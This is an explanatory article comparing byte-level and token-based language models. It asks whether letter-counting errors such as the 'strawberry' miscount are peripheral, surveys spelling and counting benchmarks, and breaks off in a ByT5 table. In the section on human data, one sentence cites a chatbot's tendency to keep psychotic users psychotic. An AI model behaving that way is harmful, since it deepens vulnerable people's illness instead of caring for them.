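# Byte-level language models as a test of whether tokenization quirks are peripheral

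## Tokens, bytes and the claim that tokenization quirks are peripheral

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one piece at a time. In nearly all such models, the pieces are tokens, chunks of text that are often several letters long, and the model handles each token as one indivisible symbol. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens before it reaches the network. Byte-level models instead work on individual bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has 256 possible values, and English text takes about one byte per letter.

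The choice between tokens and bytes bears on an argument about how closely language models resemble the people whose writing they learned from. Token-based models write working code and passable essays, but for years they also answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. Some people take such errors as a sign of something shallow or foreign in the models. Others attribute them to the input format and deny that they reveal anything about concepts, reasoning or values. Researchers can use byte-level models to test the second view by changing the input format and seeing what else changes.

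### From text to tokens

Most developers build their token vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which grew out of a compression algorithm. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026) calls it the de facto standard. The procedure starts from a large sample of text and a small set of basic symbols, commonly the 256 byte values. A program counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol, and replaces that pair with the new symbol throughout the sample. In English, an early round might join "t" and "h", and a later one might join "th" and "e". The program repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size chosen beforehand, usually between 30,000 and 300,000 entries. The Chinese model Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320. To encode a new text, the tokenizer applies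 the same merges in the same order and replaces each resulting chunk with its number in the vocabulary.

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*). 16x Prompt's *Why ChatGPT Can't Count How Many Rs in Strawberry* gives the tokens' numbers as 496, 675 and 15717. The network receives only these numbers. Each one selects a row from a table of learned vectors, the embedding table, and the network computes with those vectors. Nothing about the number 15717 indicates that "berry" has five letters or that two of them are r's. The network can learn such facts from training text in which people spell words out, but it has to learn them separately for each token.

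It also has to do so repeatedly for the same word. The GPT-4 tokenizer splits "STRAWBERRY" in capitals, preceded by an opening quotation mark, into five tokens, none of which occurs in the lower-case version. Rabe and colleagues find 22 distinct tokens among the variants of the word they list, which differ in capitals, spaces and punctuation marks. The vocabulary has eleven separate entries for "Apple".

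UTF-8, the usual standard for storing text, encodes "strawberry" as ten bytes, one for each letter: 115, 116, 114, 97, 119, 98, 101, 114, 114, 121. The three r's are the three occurrences of 114. A network that receives this sequence may still fail to count them, but the input contains the information it needs.

### Models that read bytes

In a flat byte model, every layer of the network processes every byte. The rest of the architecture can stay much the same, and the vocabulary shrinks to 256 values and a few control symbols, but sequences become longer. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which describes converting Qwen3.8-27B into a flat byte model, reports that the Qwen tokenizer averages 4.35 bytes per token in English and 3.84 in Chinese. The converted network therefore takes about four steps for each one the original took, and 16,000 bytes hold roughly as much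 text as 4,000 tokens.

A patch model takes in and puts out bytes but does most of its computation on groups of them, called patches. A small network, the local encoder, reads the bytes and pools neighbouring ones into patches. A much larger network then runs once per patch, and a second small network, the local decoder, turns the result back into single bytes. Depending on the design, a patch ends after a fixed number of bytes, at a space, where the next byte becomes hard to predict (as in Meta's Byte Latent Transformer), or where the network has learned to put a boundary. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, call the whole family "latent tokenizer" models, because they still group text into chunks, but do so inside the network. Patch models complicate the test because they drop the fixed vocabulary and restore access to the letters, but their large network still works on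 chunks.

Byte-level models still have a tokenizer, because UTF-8 is itself one, with a vocabulary of 256, as Minixhofer and colleagues point out. Gigant and colleagues also reject the common description of these models as "tokenizer-free". UTF-8 suits the Latin alphabet best, since an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three. A byte-level model therefore receives each Chinese character in three parts that mean nothing alone, whereas Qwen3.8's tokenizer almost always keeps the character whole. Byte-level models can also fail in their own ways, for instance by producing bytes that do not form a valid character. Switching from tokens to bytes replaces one encoding with a much finer one, which may shift some quirks elsewhere instead of removing them.

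Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that every leading language model relied exclusively on tokens, and Gigant and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the state of the art relies on them "almost exclusively". The evidence on byte-level models therefore comes from research systems, most of them much smaller than the products people argue about.

### Human text and non-human errors

The case for humanlike models begins with their training data. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, argued that so much training on human writing should at least make humanlike representations available to shape a model's preferences. By contrast, he says, natural selection favoured creatures that spread their genes, but those creatures had no concept of genetic fitness that could have become a motive. Language models appear to track human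 notions such as goodness and badness. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) suggested that a powerful system might learn human values from unlabelled data without anyone designing for it, though Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome by default at about 10%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* accepts this in the abstract but calls it misleading about the systems developers build.

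Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the inference in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the page *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She may become very good at it without becoming drunk, and drunkenness would spoil her predictions. In their view, learning to predict many people is a different task from being one. On a companion page, *If AIs are trained on human data*, they grant that human text makes human concepts more salient to a model but add that this "doesn't help much". As evidence, they cite strange behavior that nobody intended, such as a chatbot's tendency to keep psychotic people psychotic.

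Those two pages don't discuss spelling errors. Carlsmith, who finds it plausible that models are alien in some respects, comes closer to discussing errors of perception when he mentions image classifiers that mistake a slightly altered gorilla for a school bus. Miscounted letters come up mainly in a related debate about whether models understand text at all. In a blog post on the strawberry test, Sebastian Spicker notes that people sometimes cite it as evidence that they do not. A critic quoted in Analytics India Magazine blames tokenization directly, saying that once words have become numbers, any meaning in them is quickly lost. Language Log's *Grok (mis-)counting letters again* is milder. It concedes that counting letters is not a key criterion of intelligence, but adds that a system that confidently states a false count does not look brilliant either.

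Such errors support a conclusion about concepts or values only if anything with humanlike concepts of words would avoid them, and the reply denies that premise. Long (2025) states the reply most plainly in *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*. He lists four puzzling weaknesses: counting r's, arithmetic in older models, a Pokémon-playing model that overlooked trees it could cut down, and visual reasoning in general. He attributes all four to the model's inability to see what the question is about. Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, in *The Strawberry Problem*, likewise attribute the letter errors to tokenization and call it a fundamental limitation. A commenter on Long's post maintains that developers could fix the problem at modest cost, for example by presenting a small share of the training text as single characters.

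The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) set out the general form of this reply in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They distinguish competence, a system's capacity to meet some standard under ideal conditions, from performance, how well it does on a given occasion. A student who knows the material may fail because of nerves. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the error of inferring from a model's failure that it lacks the capacity, without checking for outside factors. In one of their examples, some researchers had found that models do well on letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Others then found that scores drop when the alphabet is given in a scrambled order, and interpreted the drop as a lack of general analogical reasoning. The first group answered that the scrambled puzzle requires counting positions in a list, which models do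 badly without tools. Millière and Rathkopf do not mention tokens there, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a later survey that draws the same distinction, names tokenization among the factors that can depress performance.

These precedents make the reply respectable but don't prove it. Anyone can blame any failure on an outside factor, so each such excuse needs its own test. Xu and Ma's *LLM The Genius Paradox* sets out to test several popular conjectures about the causes of counting errors, including tokenization, architecture and training data.

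The reply has no settled name, but its strong version can be called the "peripheral-quirk hypothesis". It claims that changing the input format can remove the quirks without changing higher-level behaviour. If true, the hypothesis would answer one objection to the humanlike view, the one based on odd errors with letters. It would not be evidence that a model's concepts or values are human, and it would not affect Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the actress in the bar.

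### Two meanings of "peripheral"

People who call the letter errors peripheral may mean that the errors start at the input, before any reasoning, or that they affect nothing outside spelling. These claims are easy to confuse, but the first does not imply the second. For example, a short-sighted child may copy words wrongly from the board. Glasses will fix the copying, but if the child has been unable to read the board for three years, they may also have fallen behind in arithmetic.

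Rabe and colleagues ran an experiment in which the two meanings lead to different conclusions. They kept the tokenizer but added spelling information to each token's embedding, using a combination of vectors for its first 16 bytes, marked for position. They trained pairs of small models from scratch, one with the addition and one without, on the same text in the same order. In the largest pair, with just over 900 million parameters, the addition raised accuracy at counting a given letter in a word from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Both models scored zero at writing words backwards and tended to write them forwards instead.

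So the missing letters accounted for part of the trouble, which supports the first meaning. The other results are evidence against the second. The model with spelling information also predicted ordinary text slightly better, an improvement that would otherwise take about 8% more computation, and scored higher on 16 of 19 general benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, its score was 71.6%, compared with 67.6% for the model without spelling information. The effect is modest, the benchmark comparison rests on one pair of models, and many of the scores are close to chance. The improvement in text prediction is better supported because it recurred in models of several sizes, and it suggests that missing letters also slightly worsen a model's performance outside spelling tasks.

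The stronger meaning is doubtful for a second reason. Millière and Rathkopf propose judging whether the cause of a failure is incidental by checking whether it belongs to the parts of the system that explain its successes. By that standard, a tokenizer is hard to classify as incidental. Gigant and colleagues found that byte-level models learn better when the input marks where tokens would begin, and they suggest that the marks help because tokens are fair approximations of units of meaning. If so, the tokenizer helps the model learn even though it hides the letters, and we should expect removing it to affect learning as well.

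### What a byte-level model could show

If the hypothesis is true, removing the tokenizer removes the quirk (the removal prediction) and changes nothing else about the model (the invariance prediction). Each prediction can hold or fail, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Quirk disappears? | Other behaviour stays the same? | What the outcome would show |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The tokenizer caused the quirk, and nothing else that the tests covered depended on the tokenizer. The hypothesis survives. |
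| Yes | No | The quirk started at the input, but the input format shapes other behaviour as well. The quirk is peripheral in origin only. |
| No | Yes | The tokenizer did not cause the quirk, which needs another explanation. The input format matters little either way. |
| No | No | The hypothesis fails on both counts, unless the byte-level model is simply worse at everything, in which case the comparison shows little about causes. |

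Real results will seldom fit just one row, because a quirk can shrink without disappearing, and what looks like one quirk may be several. Counting letters and reversing words both require knowledge of the letters, yet added spelling information helped the small models of Rabe and colleagues with counting but not with reversing. A test of the removal prediction therefore needs several letter tasks, along with matching tasks on whole words, so that a general weakness at following instructions is not mistaken for a lack of information about letters. The CUTE benchmark, which many of the later comparisons use, has this design.

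In the invariance prediction, "everything else" would have to include a model's concepts and values, since the dispute is about them. Researchers who compare byte-level and token-based models mostly measure how well they predict text and how many exam questions, programming tasks and sums they get right. Equal scores on these would be evidence that the input format does not much affect ability, but little evidence about whether two models draw the same distinctions between honesty and tact, or refuse the same requests. A gain counts against invariance just as a loss does, because if a model reasons better once it can read letters, the tokenizer was affecting its reasoning.

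### What makes a comparison fair

To attribute a difference to the input format, an experimenter has to keep the training text, the amount of computation, the number of parameters and any later fine-tuning (further training that turns a raw text predictor into, say, an assistant) the same. For example, language models tend to do worse in languages whose words break into many tokens. *The Token Tax* (2025), a study of such disparities with a focus on African languages, warns against inferring from this correlation that the tokenizer is the cause, since the amount and quality of training text vary along with the token counts.

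With flat byte models, holding everything constant at once is impossible. Rabe and colleagues use a common estimate of training cost,

C ≈ 6 · p · n,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, p the number of parameters outside the embedding table and n the number of symbols that the network processes. (The estimate leaves out attention, the mechanism by which the network relates symbols to one another, whose cost also rises with length.) Gigant and colleagues measured 4.75 bytes per token on educational web pages with the tokenizer of Llama 3. A flat byte model that reads the same text therefore has an n that is 4.75 times as large, and the experimenter must give something up. With the same text and the same p, the byte-level model costs 4.75 times as much to train. With the same cost and the same p, it reads only 21% of the text. To match both text and cost, it must have about a fifth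 of the parameters. Patch models soften this conflict, because their large network runs once per patch.

The fair comparison depends on the question. A developer who wants the best model for a given budget will compare models of equal cost. For the invariance prediction, comparing models of equal size trained on the same amount of text seems more informative, because a model trained on a fifth as much text will learn less for reasons unrelated to letters.

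Gigant and colleagues tested the advantages of tokens separately by imitating each one in byte-level models with 1.7 billion parameters. In one run, they summed the vectors of each group of four neighbouring bytes for the first 50,000 training steps, so the model processed four times as much text with the same compute. After switching to ordinary byte-by-byte training, it soon overtook the model that had read single bytes from the start. Marking where tokens begin also helped, and some of the benefit remained when the researchers withheld the marks at testing. Adding embedding parameters equivalent to a vocabulary of 35,000 helped only slightly.

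Tokens let a model read more text per unit of computation, which is a confound that a fair test should remove. Token boundaries also help a model learn, but that is an effect of the input format itself, and the invariance prediction rules out such effects.

Differences in parameter count can also complicate comparisons between byte-level and token-based models. When Zhang and colleagues cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, the language part of the model shrank from 26.9 to 24.4 billion parameters, although they didn't change the layers between the input embeddings and the output layer. Minixhofer and colleagues converted a token-based model into Bolmo 7B, a patch model with 4.5% more parameters than the original. These differences probably matter less than differences in text, since extra embedding parameters had a weak effect in experiments by Gigant and colleagues.

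Fine-tuning is the easiest condition for experimenters to overlook, especially with byteification, which converts a finished token-based model into a byte-level one by further training. That training changes more than the input format. Zhang and colleagues' model, for example, was trained on dictionaries of Chinese characters and words during its conversion. If it then does better with characters, the cause may be the bytes, the dictionaries, or both. To separate these causes, experimenters would need to give the original model the same further training with its tokenizer intact. Test conditions have to match as well. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

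### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

The invariance prediction is a claim of sameness, which is hard to demonstrate. Zhang and colleagues report that on four of seven tests, with the thinking mode off (without written-out intermediate reasoning), they detected no difference between the byte-level model and its source. Their criterion was the paired bootstrap. Both models answer the same questions. A program then draws a sample of those questions at random, with repeats allowed and as many draws as there were original questions, and computes the difference between the two models' scores. It does this thousands of times. In the usual version, the middle 95% of these differences form an interval. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference, but also with every other value in the interval.

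How wide that interval is depends mainly on the number of questions. If two models of about equal strength disagree on a share d of n questions (one right, the other wrong), the interval reaches roughly

1.96 · √(d/n)

to either side of the observed difference. Suppose that they disagree on one question in ten. HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, has 164 problems, which gives about 4.8 percentage points either way. A byte-level model could have lost four points of real ability and still pass as indistinguishable. With the 500 problems of MATH-500 the margin is about 2.8 points, and to bring it down to a single point takes some 3,850 questions. On a small enough test, nearly any two models show no significant difference.

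A claim of sameness needs a stricter procedure, called an equivalence test. The experimenter decides in advance how large a difference would still be negligible, say two points, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside that range. A small or noisy benchmark widens the interval, which makes equivalence harder to show. In an ordinary test, the same noise makes it more likely that no significant difference is found, which could be mistaken for evidence of sameness.

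Even then, the result is only an average. Two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly may fail on the same 20, or on entirely different ones and so disagree on 40. The second case would be a serious problem for the peripheral-quirk hypothesis, because the change of input would have altered which problems the model can solve. Agreement question by question is a better measure, but it needs a baseline, because two token-based models that differ only in their random initialization will also disagree on some questions. Disagreement between a byte-level model and its token-based twin counts against invariance only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

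## Spelling and counting inside ordinary token-based models

Most large models can spell a word that they receive only as a single number, such as 15717 for "berry". *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 listed the letters of 1,000 lower-case words, each a single token in its vocabulary. GPT-4 got 999 right, and its one error was "b e c k e n d" for "backend". Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, reached 99.8% if hyphens may replace the spaces between letters.

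Smaller models are less reliable. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on single tokens of five or more lower-case letters, including fragments such as "somew" and "immedi". With three worked examples in the prompt, Meta's Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly and Amber spelled 58.9%. The two models were tested on different tokens because each has its own vocabulary (128,256 entries for Llama, 32,000 for Amber). All four models named the first letter correctly more than 94% of the time and became less accurate further into the token.

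So these models have learned a good deal about letters, even though they never receive them as input. The quirk that byte-level models might remove is narrower than ignorance of spelling. To describe it, we need to know where the models encode spellings and what they can do with them.

### Where in the network a spelling becomes available

Hiraoka and Inui looked for the spellings with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict one fact from a network's internal vectors while the network stays fixed. For each of the first five letter positions, they trained a separate probe to predict which of the 26 letters was there from the token's embedding, then tested it on tokens left out of training. For the three models with large vocabularies, accuracy was above 80% for the first letter but lower at each later position. For Amber, accuracy was poor even for the first letter.

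Hiraoka and Inui then applied the same method to every layer of the network while the model was spelling. Suppose the model has already written "t o" for "token" and is about to write "k". The probe takes the vector that a given layer has just computed and predicts the next letter, which should be "k". In most of the models, accuracy started fairly high, sank in the middle layers and then rose sharply at a point they call the "breakthrough". In Llama 3 8B, this point is about 45% of the way from the first layer to the last.

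High accuracy in the last layers is expected, since those layers produce the next letter. The probe's failure on the embeddings is more informative. Every token has its own embedding, so the network can in principle look up the spelling of token 15717 the way it looks up the capital of a country. The probe failed because the embeddings seem to have no code for, say, "the third letter is k" that is shared across tokens. On this reading, a token-based model recalls a spelling as a stored fact rather than reading it from its input. That would be enough to spell a word on request, but it is less clearly enough for a task that requires doing something further with the letters.

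### CUTE: knowing a spelling and using it

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) introduces a benchmark that separates these two abilities. Most of its tasks have two matching versions, one on the letters of a word and one on the words of a sentence. The letter tasks use the 1,000 most frequent English words of at least three letters, and each prompt contains four worked examples.

The table gives an example of each task and Llama 3.1 8B's score in percent. The examples and scores come from *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025), which extends the benchmark to other languages.

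| Task | With letters | Score | With words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "there" → "t h e r e" | 99.8 | | |
| Inverse spelling | "t h e r e" → "there" | 98.4 | | |
| Contains | Is there a "c" in "there"? → No | 67.1 | Is there a "the" in "the sky is blue"? → Yes | 86.8 |
| Insertion | Add "b" after every "e" in "there" → "thebreb" | 4.2 | Add "is" after every "the" → "the is sky is blue" | 62.0 |
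| Deletion | Delete every "e" in "there" → "thr" | 56.6 | Delete every "the" → "sky is blue" | 83.7 |
| Substitution | Replace every "e" with "a" in "there" → "thara" | 34.4 | Replace every "the" with "is" → "is sky is blue" | 90.4 |
| Swapping | Swap "t" and "r" in "there" → "rhete" | 6.1 | Swap "the" and "is" → "is sky the blue" | 63.7 |

In two further tasks, the model has to choose which of two words is closer to a third, either in spelling or in meaning. For example, "horse" is closer to "house" in spelling, while "building" is closer in meaning. Guessing gives 50% on the similarity and "contains" tasks and roughly zero on the others.

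In 2024 Edman and colleagues tested 13 models with 7 to 132 billion parameters on CUTE. Nearly all could spell, and all but one chose the word closer in meaning 76% to 93% of the time. Most did no better than chance at choosing the word closer in spelling. The largest gaps were in the editing tasks, where Command-R+, with 104 billion parameters, scored 72.8 percentage points lower at inserting letters than at inserting words. Larger models generally did better, and deletion and substitution looked likely to improve with size, but scores for insertion and swapping were far lower. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which the team added later, improved on every task but was still weak at insertion and swapping.

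The conclusion that models know the spellings of their tokens but cannot use them to edit text has held up well as a description. It leaves two possible explanations. The model may be unable to access the letters when it needs them, or it may access them and then revert to familiar words, since "there" is a common string and "thebreb" is an improbable one. Edman and colleagues tried the same tasks on random strings of consonants such as "fxqg". The tokenizers have no long tokens for such strings, so they split them into pieces averaging 1.6 letters, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary words. The models did as well as before or better on every task except inverse spelling, where they did worse because they sometimes turned the letters into a real word, such as "c q n r w" into "conquer". Shorter tokens seem to help, but models may also be less likely to revert to a familiar word when given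 a random string, so the test does not separate the two explanations.

### Two explanations of letter-counting errors

CUTE has no counting task. The best-known error of all has its own literature, and two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about it.

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, blame the tokenizer for counting errors. They could not change the tokenizers of commercial models, so they changed the text. They generated random strings of the letters a and b and wrote each string in four formats, keeping the number of a's the same. In the plain string, the letters merge into tokens of two to four letters. When the letters are separated by spaces, or by commas and spaces, each letter gets its own token, though the token often includes the space. When the letters are in quotation marks and separated by commas,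 each letter's token contains only that letter.

They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini count the a's in the strings, either answering at once or first going through the string and writing down a running count. The table shows the percentage of strings for which it counted correctly, at two string lengths. Each figure is an average over 1,000 strings.

| Format | 10–20 letters, answer at once | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, answer at once | 30–40 letters, running count |
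|---|---|---|---|---|
| abbab | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| a b b a b | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| a, b, b, a, b | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| "a", "b", "b", "a", "b" | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

With a running count, the last format more than doubles accuracy on short strings and raises it from almost zero to more than half on long ones. When GPT-4o mini miscounted a long plain string, its answer was always too low, as one would expect if it missed letters inside tokens such as "abaa".

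The format changes more than the tokens, however. Letters separated by spaces already have a token each, yet accuracy with a running count was only 58.4%. Zhang, Cao and You attribute the shortfall to the attached spaces. It may also matter that a list of quoted letters resembles program code, where counting items is routine. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested only with a running count, did best with plain commas, scoring 91.4% on the long strings, against 87.3% with quotation marks and 50.6% with none of these separators. The researchers suspect that the quoted format made its written steps too long. The effect has the same direction in both models, but letter access alone can't account for its size.

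In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) studied which real words cause errors, without altering the text. For each of 10,000 English words, they asked eight models to list every letter with its count, and marked the word wrong if any count was wrong. GPT-4o, the best of the eight, failed on 17% of the words, and most of the others failed on more than half. How common a word was made no difference. Repeated letters mattered most. The number of letters in a word minus the number of different letters (12 minus 8 for "unbelievable") correlated with errors at 0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model, while the number of tokens correlated at only 0.14 to 0.30.

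Fu and colleagues then looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. Error rates were similar whether both copies were in the same token, like the r's in "berry", or in different tokens. The models also seldom listed letters that a word does not contain, and they did well with letters that occur once. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise letters but fail at counting them, and that tokenization does not play a fundamental role.

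### Access to letters and the ability to count

These findings conflict less than the conclusions do. Fu and colleagues compared two copies of a letter in one token with two copies in two tokens, but in both cases the letters were inside longer tokens. Their comparison leaves out the case that Zhang, Cao and You created, in which each letter is its own token. Their study therefore does not rule out that accuracy would have jumped in that case.

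When a word's two r's are in separate tokens, a model that can detect an r in a token needs only to add one and one. The models got this wrong about as often as when both r's were in the same token. Part of the failure must therefore come after the letters have been recognised, either in the adding or in a tendency to answer "one", which is the right answer for most letters that occur in a word.

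Zhang, Cao and You's results also suggest that a model needs both access to the letters and somewhere to keep a tally. On the short strings, quoting the letters without a running count raised accuracy by 20.6 points, and a running count on the plain string raised it by 15.6. Using both raised it by 66.7 points, far more than the sum of the separate gains. On the long strings, neither helped by itself.

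They give a theoretical reason for the second requirement. A network with a fixed number of layers can update an internal count only a fixed number of times before it answers. If it writes the count down, the number becomes part of its input and it can continue counting from there. They add that a large model should be able to count ten letters without writing anything down, so this limit explains the collapse on long strings better than it explains the errors on "strawberry".

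A model can also meet both requirements without help from the questioner by spelling the word out before it counts, which converts the word into separate letters. GPT-4 could spell words out almost without error in 2023. Most scores in this literature come from models that had to answer at once, so they are out of date for the 2026 products, which commonly reason in writing first. Spelling out does not always succeed, though. With random strings of a's and b's, the model has to spell tokens that hardly ever appear in ordinary text, which may be why a running count helped so little in the plain format. Rabe and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that many models had improved on the strawberry question, but that recent models still made mistakes on small variants of it.

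A later study, *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), divides "access" further by separating counting from position. It tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on words of four to ten letters, telling them to reply only with a number. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77.3% of the time, but located its first occurrence correctly only 43.6% of the time and its last 32.4%. Counting accuracy hardly varied with the number of tokens in the word (an average correlation of −0.05) and fell as the true count rose (−0.31), much as Fu and colleagues had found. For GPT-4o, again the best model, the strongest predictor of failure on position questions among the properties Uzan and Pinter examined was the length of the token containing the letter. The correlations are modest (about −0.25) and cannot show how a model without tokens would behave, but they suggest that a long token obscures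 the order of its letters more than their number.

That distinction may also reconcile two probing results. Hiraoka and Inui could not reliably read the third or fourth letter of a token from its embedding. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used a probe to predict how often a given letter occurs, but not where. In one of their models, Qwen2.5-3B, a linear probe was right more than 90% of the time for single tokens in the early layers, and more than 80% for whole words.

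The same models could hardly count. Datta and colleagues used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and chose the questions so that one, two and three were equally often the right answer. With an immediate answer, accuracy stayed close to the 33% that guessing would give. The Qwen and Gemma models replied "1" almost regardless of the word, and the Llama models spread their answers nearly evenly. (This casts some doubt on the 77.3% in CharBench. Most letters in a short word occur once, so a model that always answers "1" would do quite well unless the questions are balanced.)

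Datta and colleagues found that the probe could usually recover the correct count at the last token of the word, even when the model went on to answer incorrectly. The probe did less well at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the number. They then converted the vectors of intermediate layers directly into answers, to see what the model would have output had it stopped there. In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-3B, probability moved from the correct count towards "1". They conclude that the model encodes the right answer and then suppresses it.

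The second half of this conclusion goes further than the evidence. They measured the shift only on questions that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer has to overtake the right one at some point. A probe is also trained to count, so it may assemble a total from information that the network never combines. Their claim that a larger model would not help rests on models of at most 9 billion parameters. The first half is harder to dismiss. Information about how many r's a word contains gets into the network despite the tokenizer, and these models still answer badly. This fits the experiment by Rabe and colleagues, whose model still miscounted most of the time even with the spelling built into its embeddings.

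For the removal prediction, this means that a byte-level model could have perfect access to the letters and still miscount them. We should expect it to improve most on questions about position and on letter edits, and least on counting repeated letters when it has to answer immediately.

### EXECUTE: scripts that the tokenizer leaves in pieces

For some languages, token-based models already work on something close to bytes, because byte-pair encoding makes few or no merges for scripts that are rare in its sample. Averaged over five tokenizers, Edman and colleagues count 3.05 characters per token in English but 0.48 in Amharic, which is written in the Ge'ez script, so an Amharic character usually takes two or three tokens. Because the same network processes both languages, this is a natural experiment.

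They translated the sentences behind the tasks, dropped the two similarity tasks and left the instructions in English. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 75.2% in English and 96.4% in Amharic, a language it knows far less well. In percent:

| Task (letters) | English | Amharic | English in cipher | English forced into bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 13.5 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 20.9 |
| Deletion | 67.5 | 97.6 | 98.9 | 78.8 |
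| Substitution | 51.4 | 96.6 | 95.5 | 61.5 |
| Swapping | 12.7 | 93.7 | 98.3 | 29.0 |
| Average of all tasks, including those with words | 75.2 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 39.4 |

The obvious explanation is that tokenization doesn't hide the Amharic characters from the model. Edman and colleagues favour a different, or at least additional, explanation: a model that hardly knows a language has little bias towards its real words and grammatical sentences. They point to two languages with even less training text, Tamazight and Santali, where the same model averaged 95.6% and 95.2%.

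In the last two columns of the table, they try to separate the explanations. For the cipher, they replaced each Latin letter with an Amharic character. The underlying text is still English, but the tokenizer breaks it into bytes and the model does not recognise it. The model scored higher on the cipher than on any of the real languages. In the other version, they kept the Latin letters and forced the tokenizer to encode them byte by byte. If access to the letters were all that mattered, this version should have matched the cipher. Scores on letter edits rose by only about 7 to 16 points, and scores on word tasks collapsed, with word insertion falling from 96.6% to 1.4%.

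The comparison isn't decisive because the model was rarely trained on English in this form and can't read it reliably. Its answers contained random capitals, extra spaces and endless repetitions. Edman and colleagues expect that some fine-tuning on such input would raise the scores considerably. As it stands, the test shows that giving bytes to a model trained on tokens doesn't make it a byte-level model.

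Their Chinese results, which they don't use for this purpose, suggest that ignorance of the language is not the whole explanation. Llama 3.3 has seen plenty of Chinese, and most Chinese characters have their own token. It inserted characters correctly 92.6% of the time and swapped them correctly 92.1% of the time. Chinese words average only about one and a half characters, which makes these edits easier than English ones, but word length probably doesn't account for a gap of about 80 points. Missing merges are not sufficient either, since Qwen 2.5 7B averaged only 41.9% in Amharic and could spell fewer than one word in a hundred. Most likely, separate characters make the edits possible, a capable model is needed to carry them out, and strong habits in a language interfere. If so, a byte-level model that is fluent in English would still have those habits.

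EXECUTE also includes tasks below the character level. Most Chinese characters consist of components that readers of Chinese can see, such as 日 ("sun") in 晚 ("evening"). Llama 3.3 gave a character's components correctly 1.8% of the time, and the best model tested, Qwen 2.5 32B, reached 16.4%. Here the token is the whole character, so the model's input doesn't show its parts. Switching to bytes would not fix this as it does for English letters, because the three bytes of a Chinese character don't correspond to its components.

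## ByT5 compared with its token-based twin mT5

In May 2021, Google Research published the first large comparison of a token-based model with a byte-level model built to the same recipe. In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) changed the token-based model mT5 as little as they could to make it read and write bytes. Many earlier byte and character models used special architectures to shorten the sequence, but ByT5 processes the full byte sequence with a standard architecture. It comes in five sizes, from 300 million to 12.9 billion parameters, each matched to an mT5 model of the same total size.

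ByT5 and mT5 are both encoder-decoder models. One stack of layers, the encoder, reads the whole input at once, and a second stack, the decoder, writes the output piece by piece. In pretraining, the models filled in gaps in web text from about a hundred languages. The researchers then fine-tuned them separately for each task.

### How mT5 became ByT5

mT5 has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, and each token needs a vector in the embedding table and another in the output layer. In the smallest mT5, these vectors take up 85% of all parameters. ByT5's vocabulary has only 259 entries, which frees nearly all of that space. Xue and colleagues used it to widen the layers. In the smallest model, the vector at each position grew from 512 numbers to 1,472, and in the largest from 4,096 to 4,672.

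They also made the encoder deeper than the decoder, because byte-level models did better that way. The Large model, the third of five sizes, has 24 encoder and 24 decoder layers in mT5 but 36 and 12 in ByT5. They lengthened the gaps in the pretraining text from an average of three tokens (about 12 bytes) to 20 bytes, since a short gap often covers only part of a word and is too easy to fill.

ByT5 and mT5 have the same total number of parameters, and both trained for a million steps on sequences of 1,024 symbols. An mT5 token averages 4.1 bytes in this corpus, so ByT5 trained on only about a quarter as much text. The computation was similar, though ByT5 needed 13% to 25% more arithmetic per sequence.

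### Spelling, pronunciation and noisy text

Three of the tasks concern single words. Transliteration converts South Asian words from Latin letters to their native script. The pronunciation task converts a word to phonetic symbols. Inflection produces a requested form of a word, such as "ate" from "eat" and "past".

| Task | mT5 Small | ByT5 Small | mT5 XXL | ByT5 XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
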